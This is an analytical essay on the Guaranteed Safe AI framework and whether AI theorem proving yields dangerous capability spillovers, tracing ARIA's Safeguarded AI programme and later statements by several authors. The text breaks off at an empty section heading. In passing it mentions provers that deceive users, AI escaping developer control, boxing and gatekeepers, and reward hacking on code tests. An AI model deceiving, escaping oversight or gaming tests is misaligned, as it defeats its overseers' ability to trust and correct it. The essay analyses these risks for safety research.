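# How the Guaranteed Safe AI authors weigh the capability spillovers of AI theorem proving

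## The framework and the work it gives to AI

Guaranteed Safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that its effects on the world will stay within stated limits. Seventeen researchers, led by David "davidad" Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in May 2024. Their plan relies on AI that can prove theorems, because the proofs it needs are very hard to get otherwise, and they treat progress in AI theorem proving as helpful to safety. They do not discuss whether the same progress might also make AI more capable in other, dangerous ways. The closest they come is arguing that a theorem-proving AI would itself be safe to train.

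Several of the authors noticed how far their separate research agendas had converged when they met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, while Jeannette Wing, Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett and Alessandro Abate come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a program or system meets a precise specification. The authors worry most about highly autonomous, generally intelligent AI systems and about AI used where a failure could cost lives, and for these they want stronger assurance than a record of passed tests.

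### The three components

The authors define a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee (Definition 3.1). A world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce that guarantee. The system may use a set of world models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single one.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It needs to cover only what the specification and the system's job require, but it has to include what is uncertain. Some uncertainty comes with known odds, like the roll of a die. Where nobody can give odds, the guarantee has to hold for every possibility the model allows. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It might forbid the system from copying itself to other computers or communicating outside certain channels. The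 verifier then proves how far the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least puts bounds on it, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

One of the authors' examples is translating old software from the programming language C into Rust. C leaves the handling of memory to the programmer, and mistakes in handling it cause a large share of security holes. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. If an AI does the translating, the "world" is a computer running programs, so the world model is a mathematical account of what programs in each language do when they run. A first attempt at a specification could require the Rust program to give the same output as the C program for every input. The verifier must then prove that the AI's translation does so. This is about as favourable a case as possible, because experts can write down nearly all of the world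 that matters, which they can't do for a robot in a hospital.

### The scale of danger

The authors use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) to say which systems need which safeguards. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's examples are a language model from 2018 and an AI that has learned only to play chess. Because the levels are based on danger rather than skill, even a program that can beat every human at chess can be ASL-1. ASL-2 systems show early signs of dangerous capabilities. For instance, they may give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical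 use.

A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer, or if it shows low-level autonomous capabilities. In 2023 Anthropic set the threshold for autonomy at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to master to replicate itself. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. A 2024 argument about "ASL-4 systems" is therefore about systems more dangerous than those at ASL-3, with no agreed threshold between the two levels.

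The GS AI authors wrote in May 2024, and their arguments rest on what "ASL" meant then. In October 2024 Anthropic began to use the term for groups of safeguards and stopped using it for models. By the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had also stopped defining future levels by fixed lists of controls, which it had found too rigid.

### What AI would write

Most of the world has no ready-made mathematical description, and the authors expect AI to write much of what is missing. They grade world models by how far a user can rely on them:

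- **Level 0:** there is no explicit world model. The developers' assumptions lie unstated in the training data and the design.
- **Level 1:** a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learning system that generates probabilistic causal models, meaning models of what causes what and with what odds. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed.
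- **Level 3:** one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps with AI as their author, that human experts have audited in full.
- **Level 4:** models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** no world model at all, because the specification holds in every possible world.

One route is to have language models write probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that includes random choices. Each run produces one possible outcome, and many runs show how likely different outcomes are. A language model could read what engineers and scientists have written about a chemical plant, for example, and turn it into such a program. Because the result is code, experts can read it line by line, challenge it and correct it. Once they have audited all of it, the program counts as a level 3 model.

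Another route starts from data. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a model M deserves after observations D:

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) × P(M)

A model's credence depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how likely it made the observations. There are far too many possible models to calculate this for each one, so approximate Bayesian inference trains a neural network to produce models roughly in proportion to their credence. This keeps rival explanations that fit the data about equally well, and the verifier can then require the AI system to be safe under every one with substantial credence. A distribution learned this way is at level 2. It also needs human experts to reach level 3, and their time may well be the limiting factor, since an AI can write models much faster than anyone can audit them.

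AI would help with specifications by suggesting them, criticising the ones people suggest, and looking for cases where two candidates require different behaviour. The last is probably the most useful, because it turns an abstract choice into a concrete one. Suppose the C program has a memory error, so that an overlong password makes it print parts of other users' data. The first specification requires the same output for every input, so the Rust version would have to leak the data too. A rival specification requires the same output only on inputs where the C program commits no memory error, and forbids memory errors everywhere. An AI that finds the overlong password can show the programmer exactly where the two specifications differ, and the programmer will have no trouble choosing. The programmer still has to make the choice, because there is no procedure for checking a specification against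 what people really want.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Such a procedure exists for proofs, so the authors can give much of the work to AI without having to trust it.

Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible sequences of steps grows so quickly. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers 10 plausible moves, a blind search faces 10^20 sequences, and real proofs about software run to many thousands of steps. The search may also never finish, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Checking a proof is much easier. A checker goes through the steps in order and tests whether each follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule, so the 20-step proof takes 20 small checks. Proof assistants such as Lean, programs in which people write proofs in a formal language, do this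 mechanically, and the part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid is small enough for experts to examine closely.

It doesn't matter much where a proof comes from, because a wrong proof will fail the check even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable or trying to deceive its users. Users still have to trust the checker and their own reading of the theorem, since a correct proof of the wrong statement will also pass.

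A full proof will often be out of reach, so the framework also allows weaker guarantees. The verifier may prove that the probability of violating the specification is below some bound. Weaker still, it may prove that the system converges towards satisfying the specification as its data or computing power grows, without bounding the probability of a violation at any particular time.

### Where a proof stops

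All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. If the model is wrong about the world, the proof is still valid and the system may still do harm. In a footnote the authors put a number on this. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, the chance that it errs is at most ε. Then it gets any one step right with probability at least 1 − ε, and n steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For as long as the model is right, whatever the proof establishes holds in the real world as well. A proof that covers n steps therefore gives real-world confidence of at least

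(1 − ε)^n

For a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 (ε = 0.001), this comes to about 0.905 over n = 100 steps and about 0.37 over 1,000.

The 0.905 figure is a lower bound, because many errors in a world model will be harmless, and operators can watch for signs that the model has gone wrong and switch the AI to a safe mode in which they can disable it. Still, 0.905 is a weak guarantee for a system that could cause a catastrophe. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure reliability in nines, so a success probability of 90% has one nine and 99.99% has four. They argue that existential risks require ever more nines, because humanity cannot let such a failure happen even once. The example has barely one nine. When nε is small, the chance of an error is roughly nε, so each additional nine requires a world model about ten times as accurate or a task about a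 tenth as long.

A better prover does not directly raise the figure, because neither ε nor n depends directly on it, but it could help indirectly. A strong prover might handle a broader set of world models at once, which would make ε smaller because a broader set is less likely to leave out the truth. It might also supply the proofs that level 4 requires, linking a model of a machine to the laws of physics. Both uses still need someone to develop models that fit the world, which takes observation and scientific judgment. The safety benefit to be weighed against the possible harms of AI theorem proving therefore depends on progress in world modelling that theorem proving alone will not bring.

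### What spillover would mean

Capability spillover is progress made for one purpose, here proving theorems, that also makes AI more capable in other, possibly dangerous ways. Two years before the GS AI paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika raised a similar worry about what they called "capabilities externalities". They warned that naïve attempts to advance safety can backfire, and proposed judging research by how it affects the balance between safety and general capabilities.

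Progress is safety-differential if it helps safety more than it helps dangerous capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar idea, "differential safety progress", as technical improvements that disproportionately improve the safety of AI systems relative to their other attributes. Work on theorem proving could speed up dangerous AI somewhat and still be safety-differential, provided it speeds up safety more.

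Ren and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of settling such questions by argument alone. They found it hard to predict beforehand which safety benchmarks would track general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety benchmarks followed that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that developers had used to measure alignment with human preferences. Two of the 12 capability benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist of mathematics problems, so the score counts skill at mathematics as part of general capability. This is only suggestive for theorem proving, because those problems call for answers in ordinary notation rather than machine-checkable proofs, and a correlation across models does not show how training on proofs would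 affect any one of them.

A capability is dual-use if it serves harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. Anthropic applied the term to AI systems in general in its 2023 policy. Reasoning about programs is clearly dual-use because the skill that lets an AI prove that software has no memory errors is close to the skill of finding such errors, and whoever finds one can repair or exploit it.

Whether a proving AI is itself dangerous is a separate question from whether building it advances dangerous AI elsewhere. The first depends on what the system can do, who can use it, and what would happen if somebody stole it or it escaped its developers' control. The second depends on where the methods, data and people go afterwards. A laboratory could keep its prover on isolated computers, release only checked proofs, and harm nobody. But if it also published its training method, another company could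 use that method to build a more capable general-purpose agent, even though the prover itself remained harmless. The GS AI authors address only the danger of the proving AI itself, which they consider low.

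## Why the paper calls a theorem-proving AI low-risk

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) claim almost in passing that a theorem-proving AI is low-risk. The claim appears in the discussion of the verifier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where they have to explain who will write all the proofs.

### The shortage of people who can write proofs

The paper grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. From level 1 to level 5, developers test the system more and more thoroughly, ending with tools that monitor its internal states while searching for inputs that make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, the tests would cover every possible input if they ran forever, but in practice developers have to stop at some point. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the testing stops. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of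 failure, and a full formal proof lowers that bound to zero relative to the world model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

The authors want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. They consider level 9 sufficient where there is a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check the proof. But somebody still has to produce it, and proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes highly specialised labour. Mathematical proofs can also take a lot of work to formalise. Christian Szegedy, one of the paper's core authors, had earlier written in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it took more than 20 person-years to put the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, into a form that a machine could check.

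The authors propose training AI to do this work. They think systems without ASL-4 capabilities may be able to automate much of it at a near-expert level "without raising significant safety concerns".

### The training loop

An AI that learns to prove theorems needs formal theorems to practise on, and people have written few of them. Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language. The proposed training loop therefore includes autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. It runs as follows:

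1. An ASL-3 system indexes the existing literature of mathematics and computer science, formal and informal, so that later models can look up relevant definitions and results.
2. Language models of similar ability extract statements and definitions from the texts and formalise them. They learn partly from a small but growing stock of translations that people have checked. They also learn by translating in both directions, with training that penalises them when a statement comes back changed.
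3. Another model learns to write proofs from the formal theorems that already exist.
4. Translator and prover then train together by reinforcement learning. The translator produces a formal statement, and the prover tries to prove it, perhaps using the informal proof as a sketch. The prover trains on its successful proofs. The translator trains on those of its translations that the prover has proved and that also help to prove other statements, as the informal originals do.

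Translations must be useful as well as provable because a provable translation can still be wrong. For example, a correct formal version of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes is "for every n there is a p such that p > n and p is prime." If the translator omits the last condition, the prover only has to show that every n has a larger number, and it can choose n + 1. A translator trained on that success would learn to drop conditions, because a weakened theorem is never harder to prove than the full one and is often trivial. The mistake is exposed when the theorem is used in another proof. The standard proof that the number e is transcendental (not a root of any polynomial with integer coefficients) needs a prime larger than a certain bound, and the mistranslation doesn't guarantee that the larger number is prime.

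Szegedy anticipated this danger in 2019, when he listed among the possible failures a system that trains on its own mistranslations and so produces worse and worse ones. He suggested trying to prove each candidate translation without the earlier results on which the informal text relies. If that is easy, the translation has probably lost something. Even so, he called this filtering "one of the most critical and weakest point of our proposal". Usefulness is a better filter, but a translation can be useful and still differ slightly from what its author meant. That difference may matter little in pure mathematics, but in a safety specification it could mean a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

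In 2022 Wu, Jiang and colleagues tested part of the loop in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's Codex model translate competition problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and judged 38 of a sample of 150 translations perfect. They then had a prover attempt statements translated this way and retrained it on the proofs it found, which raised its success rate on a standard benchmark from 29.6% to 35.2%. The prover improved even though most of the sampled translations had faults, which makes sense, because it can learn from a valid proof even when the theorem is mistranslated. The translator stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test the riskier half of the loop, in which the translator learns from its own output.

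### The argument that the prover is safe

The authors support the safety claim with an example, an agent that meets four conditions:

1. It interacts only with a formal theorem prover.
2. All it can do there is add to a library of formal facts.
3. Its training exposes it only to mathematics and computer science.
4. It has no ASL-4 capabilities.

They argue that such an agent would never encounter an action that could meaningfully influence the real world. It would learn to communicate with people only to formalise statements, reason about them and develop related theories, and would have no significant knowledge of anything else. This limits its potential for power-seeking, meaning the pursuit of resources or influence as a means to another end.

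Dalrymple and colleagues assume the fourth condition, that a near-expert prover would stay below ASL-4, without showing it. Their reading of the scale makes the condition harder to judge, because they take ASL-4 and above to refer generally to human-level and superhuman intelligence, whereas Anthropic's levels measure danger. A brilliant prover that can do nothing else might count as ASL-1 on Anthropic's reading, but its level on Dalrymple and colleagues' reading is much less clear.

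The condition about training fits the loop badly. The loop starts from an ASL-3 system, two levels above a chess program. In its last step, the authors assume that the translator and prover are both large language models, which developers normally train on a broad range of internet text before specialising them. This broad training may be hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues estimated that the largest library of Isabelle proofs made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data, and they knew of almost no text that paired Isabelle with English. Codex could translate only because it had learned so much else. A prover built on such a model would have learned a great deal about the outside world before being specialised for theorem proving.

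An agent trained only on mathematics and computer science would still know a lot about some sensitive subjects. Computer science includes how to break into computers, how to train AI systems, and how researchers try to contain them. The authors mention that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and they cite a review of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. A prover trained on that review would have learned that software restrictions do not fully control what a chip does.

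So the low-risk claim depends mostly on the first two conditions, which amount to boxing, or keeping an AI safe by limiting the channels through which it can act. Elsewhere, the authors distinguish GS AI from boxing because their framework puts a formal verification of the AI's output between the AI and the world. The prover has no such protection, since a proof checker establishes only that a proof is valid, not that the prover's effects on the world are acceptable. Still, the direct risk looks small if the prover runs on isolated machines.

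All four conditions describe the agent. None restricts what its developers do with their methods and data, so the argument does not address spillover. The reinforcement learning step seems the most likely to spread, because it needs only tasks whose answers a machine can check, and programming has many such tasks. A general-purpose agent trained this way would meet none of the first three conditions.

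### The same loop as a route to general AI

Szegedy's paper, which the authors cite for the loop, had a much larger aim. In the July 2019 draft, Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within the next decade. He wrote that the best chance of achieving this was to create "a super-human mathematician first". In the draft's abstract, he proposed using the system as a "general purpose reasoning component in other AI systems".

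A year later, Szegedy (2020) published a more cautious version under the same title in Benzmüller and Miller's *Intelligent Computer Mathematics*. He no longer refers to a superhuman mathematician, writing instead that machines will "rival" humans, and the abstract no longer mentions other AI systems. In the body of the paper, however, he still writes of infusing "strong reasoning capabilities into other AI systems", and his conclusions include "a general purpose reasoning module to be used in other AI systems".

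He reasoned that mathematics is reasoning about anything people have specified formally. He therefore conjectured that a system that could learn every branch of it would probably cope with any science, as far as that science can be formalised precisely. This limit matters because most of the world has no formal description.

Szegedy's hope is compatible with the safety argument. A prover might be superb at formal reasoning and have almost no knowledge of money, cities or people, and in isolation it would be about as harmless as the authors suppose. But the safety argument relies on the prover lacking that knowledge, and someone could connect it to a model with extensive knowledge of the world. The combined system would then have both the reasoning skill and the knowledge.

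GS AI would also help supply the missing formal descriptions. Its world models are meant to cover things like the human body and the climate. A system that reasons well over such models can make plans as well as check them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that automated planning is closely related to theorem proving, and that a planner can produce plans that reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification. Someone else could use the same planner without the safety specification.

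The earlier paper had already linked this loop to general AI. But only one of the seventeen authors wrote that paper, and they cite it for its training method, so it would be unfair to attribute its ambitions to the other sixteen.

### The benefits the authors expect

Despite these worries, there are several reasons to think that better provers would help safety more than they help dangerous AI. One concerns the "safety tax", the authors' term for the extra cost of making a system safe. A high tax tempts developers to cut corners. Thorough testing is expensive, and developers presumably have to pay for it again with each new system, whereas they pay much of the cost of verification only once, when people work out specifications and build the methods.

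Let F be that one-off cost, v the cost of verifying one more system, and t the cost of testing one thoroughly. For n systems, verification is cheaper when F + nv < nt, which means

n > F / (t − v)

provided that v is less than t. If F were 100 times t, and v a tenth of t, verification would be the cheaper option from the 112th system onwards. Better provers lower v and probably part of F, so the break-even point comes sooner.

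The real saving would be smaller. A hospital robot and a power grid need different world models, so part of F recurs with each new use, and the authors also want developers to keep testing. Still, this is their best reason for expecting provers to favour safety, because it describes how the safe option could become cheaper. They add that such methods would keep up better with AI progress, which otherwise threatens to outpace progress in safety.

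Another benefit is replacing buggy software (Example 4.6). An AI "Software Engineer" would work out what an old program was supposed to do, settle the specification with the people who depend on it, and write a new version with a proof that it has no bugs. Attackers would then have far fewer ways in. The authors consider attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, possibly one of the largest sources of catastrophic risk, so the gain could be very large. Unlike the isolated prover, however, this agent talks to people, reads the code of real systems, and has to recognise their flaws in order to remove them. The low-risk argument therefore does not cover the agent needed for this benefit.

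Proofs could also help rivals cooperate. Two states that distrust each other might agree on a specification for their AI systems, and each could then check the other's proof with its own checker. The authors compare this with nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because they could verify each other's compliance. If such agreements slowed a race to build dangerous AI, that benefit might outweigh considerable capability spillover. The parties would still have to agree on the world model and make sure that the system with the proof is the one actually running. The authors suggest tamper-evident hardware, with proofs of its own, to address the second problem.

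Finally, the authors expect general AI progress to improve theorem proving anyway, and more capable AI to make good specifications easier to write. This fits the 2022 experiments, in which Wu and colleagues gave three sizes of Google's PaLM model a school problem about girls lining up in rows, and only the largest formalised it correctly. If provers improve mainly because general models do, safety researchers who work on proving add little to dangerous capabilities. They also add less to safety, because much of the progress would have come without them. The authors discuss how general capabilities help proving, but not how much proving might help general capabilities.

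### The missing argument about dual use

The paper's text suggests that the authors think AI theorem proving advances safety more than capabilities. They expect it to have large safety benefits, consider the prover low-risk, and recommend much more work on the whole agenda, but they do not defend this view against the possibility of capability spillovers. The words "dual-use", "externalities" and "differential" do not appear in the July 2024 version or its appendices. The authors cite a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and a third colleague, but not the 2022 paper in which Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about capabilities externalities.

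*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats DNA synthesis as dual-use, noting that it can improve human health and can also cause great harm, and proposes a verified system to refuse dangerous sequences (Example 4.7). It makes no comparable observation about theorem proving.

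## What individual authors have said and done since

In April 2025, eleven months after the paper appeared, a funding programme led by Dalrymple described closely related work as potentially dual-use and attached strict conditions to it. By the end of the year the programme had dropped the work, and Dalrymple planned to give the leading AI laboratories tools for improving formal reasoning. Other authors have argued that proofs favour defenders, that safety is in a race with capabilities, or that the same training data can make AI both safer and more capable. None of these positions represents all seventeen authors.

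### Whether proofs favour defenders

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, answered critics of GS AI in early 2025, partly with an argument about cybersecurity. She wrote that an AI assistant that finds and fixes bugs is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit them. But if a program is proven to do only what its specification allows, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to look for. She thought this might let defenders leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game".

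ARIA (2026) reported in April 2026 that Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple as director of the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds ambitious research. The programme's £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), develops her argument. At present a defender has to secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one working chain of exploits. ARIA blames this on how people build software. In what it calls "pure cyber", an attacker can only send bits to code running on hardware, so defenders can in principle specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else.

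Pure cyber excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so by ARIA's figures most of the cost comes from attacks that these proofs do not prevent.

Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. A verified program protects only the people who use it, but a better bug-finder works against all unverified software, which is nearly all software because verification has been so slow. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, expects the move to provably safe technology to be very challenging and says it "may involve great hardship and loss of life". Ammann may well be right about the eventual outcome, but spillover could do harm before then.

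Better provers also require more reliable proof checkers. ARIA expects AI-driven proof search to find whatever flaws the checkers have, and a bug in a checker can let a prover "prove" a false statement. ARIA therefore invites teams to verify the checkers too.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was developed and was offered co-authorship, but he does not believe the agenda's core claims. He agreed that better software security would be very valuable, and that AI might change the economics enough to achieve it. He doubted that this amounted to an AI safety agenda, though he later added that it could be part of one. More broadly, he complained that advocates of GS AI cite well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI when arguing that it is important. If he is right, the tradeoff between safety benefits and capability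 spillovers looks worse than the paper suggests, because theorem proving would advance just as much while the safety benefit would mostly be fewer bugs.

One reply to Hatfield-Dodds was that developers cannot keep a powerful AI under control if a hostile state can steal it. This is a good reason to count secure software as part of AI safety, and ARIA's call lists protecting AI model weights among its targets. But secure software is still a smaller benefit than a guarantee about what the AI itself will do.

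Andrew Dickson, another critic, doubts that proofs can be extended to the physical world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology do not have "anything like complete symbolic rule sets", and that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replied that a safety guarantee can rest on a much narrower question. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that would let it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits that it is too hard for now. This dispute matters for spillover because proofs are most likely to work for software, where skill at proving is also most obviously dual-use.

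Ammann also would not automate world modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deceptions could then enter the model unnoticed. She preferred narrow AI systems, fluent in the modelling language, that help human experts write models they can audit. Narrow systems would also limit spillover, although that was not her reason for preferring them.

Finally, she denied that AI able to use formal methods implies a "hard take-off", a sudden runaway growth in AI capabilities. She observed that programming assistants and steady gains on mathematics benchmarks already showed similar abilities, and no hard take-off had followed. That is reasonable evidence against a hard take-off as of early 2025, but it doesn't address a gradual speed-up, which is the more likely form of spillover.

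### The race that Omohundro and Tegmark describe

Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher, had argued for provable safety before they joined the GS AI paper. Their *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) proposes putting "gatekeepers" between powerful AI systems and the world. A gatekeeper allows an untrusted AI's proposed action only if the AI supplies a valid proof that the action meets the specification. In one of their examples, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on an approved list, even if an AI tried to trick it. Omohundro insists on proofs because he thinks powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness that nobody has ruled out.

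In a comment on Ammann's reply to the critics, Omohundro described "a race between using AI for capabilities and using it for safety". He welcomed two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, as signs that AI theorem proving and verified software would soon be powerful and widely available. Later in the comment, he warned that even a model running on a phone might be able to cause harm, citing R1 again along with Microsoft's rStar-Math, a method for teaching small models to reason about mathematics.

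Omohundro sees both hope and danger in the progress of AI theorem proving. He concludes that people should hurry to build infrastructure that AI cannot subvert, and he does not suggest slowing work on provers. Describing the situation as a race makes sense if capabilities will advance whatever safety researchers do, but it leaves out the possibility that their own work on proving advances capabilities as well as safety.

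Hatfield-Dodds had objected that a powerful AI tool is easy to turn into an agent. Omohundro accepts that this is a problem. He thinks an AI that only receives formal problems and returns solutions with proofs needs no goals of its own. He also wants hardware with proven limits on how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself. But he is counting on AI to make such designs cheap, so capable provers would exist for some time before the hardware meant to contain them.

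Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposed that people stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks directly, and instead have the networks learn new algorithms and write them out as ordinary software with proofs. In this process, which he calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark said that if Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

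The plan depends on how much of its knowledge a network can turn into code. People can do this with a modest fraction of what they know, and cats cannot do it at all. Tegmark conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence and that networks close to superintelligence would therefore be very good at it.

Even if he is right, the knowledge left inside the network could grow. Let K be the amount a network knows and f the fraction it can export. The remainder is

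(1 − f)K

If K rises from 100 units to 1,000 while f, the exported share, rises from 20% to 50%, the exported part grows from 20 units to 500, but the part left behind also grows, from 80 to 500. Somebody also has to train the network and resist deploying it. Tegmark's conjecture makes resisting harder, because the most capable networks would be both the most useful for vericoding and the most tempting to use directly.

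He credited recent gains in automatic proving to progress in language models, and expected his audience to bring further gains by "making better AI systems". He did not discuss what else those systems might do, or how people might misuse better provers.

### ARIA's conditions

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA had £59 million, of which it planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for machine learning. That organisation would fine-tune a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available, to write world models, reason over them, verify that plans were safe, and train controllers for physical systems. The first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), published in April, required the organisation to be a non-profit whose board's sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. For-profit companies and universities could not host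 the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. The organisation would also have to review each decision to release anything, including publications and model weights.

ARIA's reasons come close to the concern that the 2024 paper leaves out. ARIA said that the capabilities would have a "potential dual-use nature" and "substantial misuse risks", and it wanted security good enough to stop them from spreading "unintentionally and irreversibly". In June, ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025) specified a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights or "concrete algorithmic ideas". Protecting the weights keeps a dangerous system from people who might misuse it, while protecting the ideas is a precaution against spillover.

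ARIA's warning covered all four abilities together, so these documents do not show that it considered a theorem prover dangerous in itself. A system that models the world and trains controllers is much closer to a capable agent than the isolated prover in the paper. But verification was one of the four abilities, and the conditions made no exception for it.

### The cancellation and the open toolkit

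ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the selection close to the 1 October application deadline. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, supported that impression. He now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive soon "by default". He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win, so when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed. He did not give misuse as a reason.

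The programme instead put more effort into its toolkit for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. ARIA had always meant this toolkit to be open source, but Dalrymple now described a new use for it. Frontier laboratories are eager for hard tasks to train their next models on, and he wanted them to use the toolkit "to advance formal reasoning capabilities".

He thought it would give them a better training signal than ordinary code tests. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. A proof has to cover every possible input, so cheating is much harder. Dalrymple called the arrangement a "win-win", because models that became better at proving things with the toolkit would also make it more valuable. He did not mention what else the models' improved reasoning might be used for.

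The cancellation weakens the worry about spillover from the original grant. Suppose frontier laboratories would reach some level of proving ability in a year anyway, and a safety project brings this forward by a month. The project is then responsible for one month of extra risk and one month of extra benefit. If the ability is coming by default, funding it does little harm or good, and it makes sense to spend the money on tools that use it to verify firewalls and power grids. Laboratories have less reason to build those tools themselves, and the tools would keep protecting people long after the month had passed.

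The same argument does not justify using the toolkit to train frontier models. If the toolkit is "invaluable" to the laboratories, as Dalrymple suggested it could be, it will speed up their progress in reasoning. If it hardly speeds them up, the training half of the win-win is small. A middle possibility is that the toolkit mainly steers training towards correct code and away from reward hacking, which would be a real gain for safety. But the improved models would still be general-purpose, without any of the restrictions that made the paper's isolated prover look safe.

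ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives another reason for the programme's change of direction, which is that progress at the frontier had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If such AI is openly available, strict secrecy at one small non-profit protects much less than ARIA had hoped, though the capabilities are no less dangerous.

In May 2026 the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, confirmed that the £18 million had gone to tooling. It makes work on the toolkit open source or permissively licensed by default. The thesis relies on "fleets of AI agents" to do most of the proving, and these are very different from the narrow assistants Ammann had preferred a year earlier.

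Governance remains in the thesis as a research topic. Ammann asks how institutions can keep these capabilities accountable and open to challenge, and how to mitigate the downsides of AI-enabled research instead of leaving them "as externalities". These are good questions, but the 2025 calls went further by imposing conditions on whoever did the work. The thesis treats AI's growing ability to attack computers as a reason to hurry, but does not discuss misuse of the toolkit itself. The cybersecurity call of the same month is open to industry and universities, and requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. Publication makes sense there because outsiders need to inspect a proof before they can trust it.

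### Capability as the aim

Christian Szegedy treats more capable AI as part of the purpose of AI theorem proving, as he did in his 2019 draft. In September 2025, when he was chief scientist of the start-up Morph Labs, he discussed "verifiable superintelligence" on the TWIML AI Podcast. According to the summary of the episode, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasted the informal reasoning of language models, which is prone to errors and subversion, with formal reasoning that a machine can check. He presented such checking as a path to safety and as a source of high-quality data for training models that could surpass human scientists in specialised domains.

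When a checker accepts a proof, people can rely on the result, and developers also gain a training example that no human had to grade. As a system produces more verified reasoning, developers have more material for training its successor to reason better. Szegedy wants this capability as well as the safety, so "spillover" is an odd word for it because it implies a side effect.

He has continued in the same direction at Math, Inc., a company he founded, whose system Gauss formalises mathematics. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, announced a formalisation of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American reported that Gauss later, using only a paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, produced about 120,000 lines of Lean that have since passed verification.

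By May 2026 Szegedy had a bet with the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026, according to The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026). The hosts also reported his view that Lean and autoformalization are the missing piece for trustworthy AI. The bet returned to the idea of a superhuman mathematician, which he had dropped from the published version of his paper in 2020.

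### Bengio and the other authors

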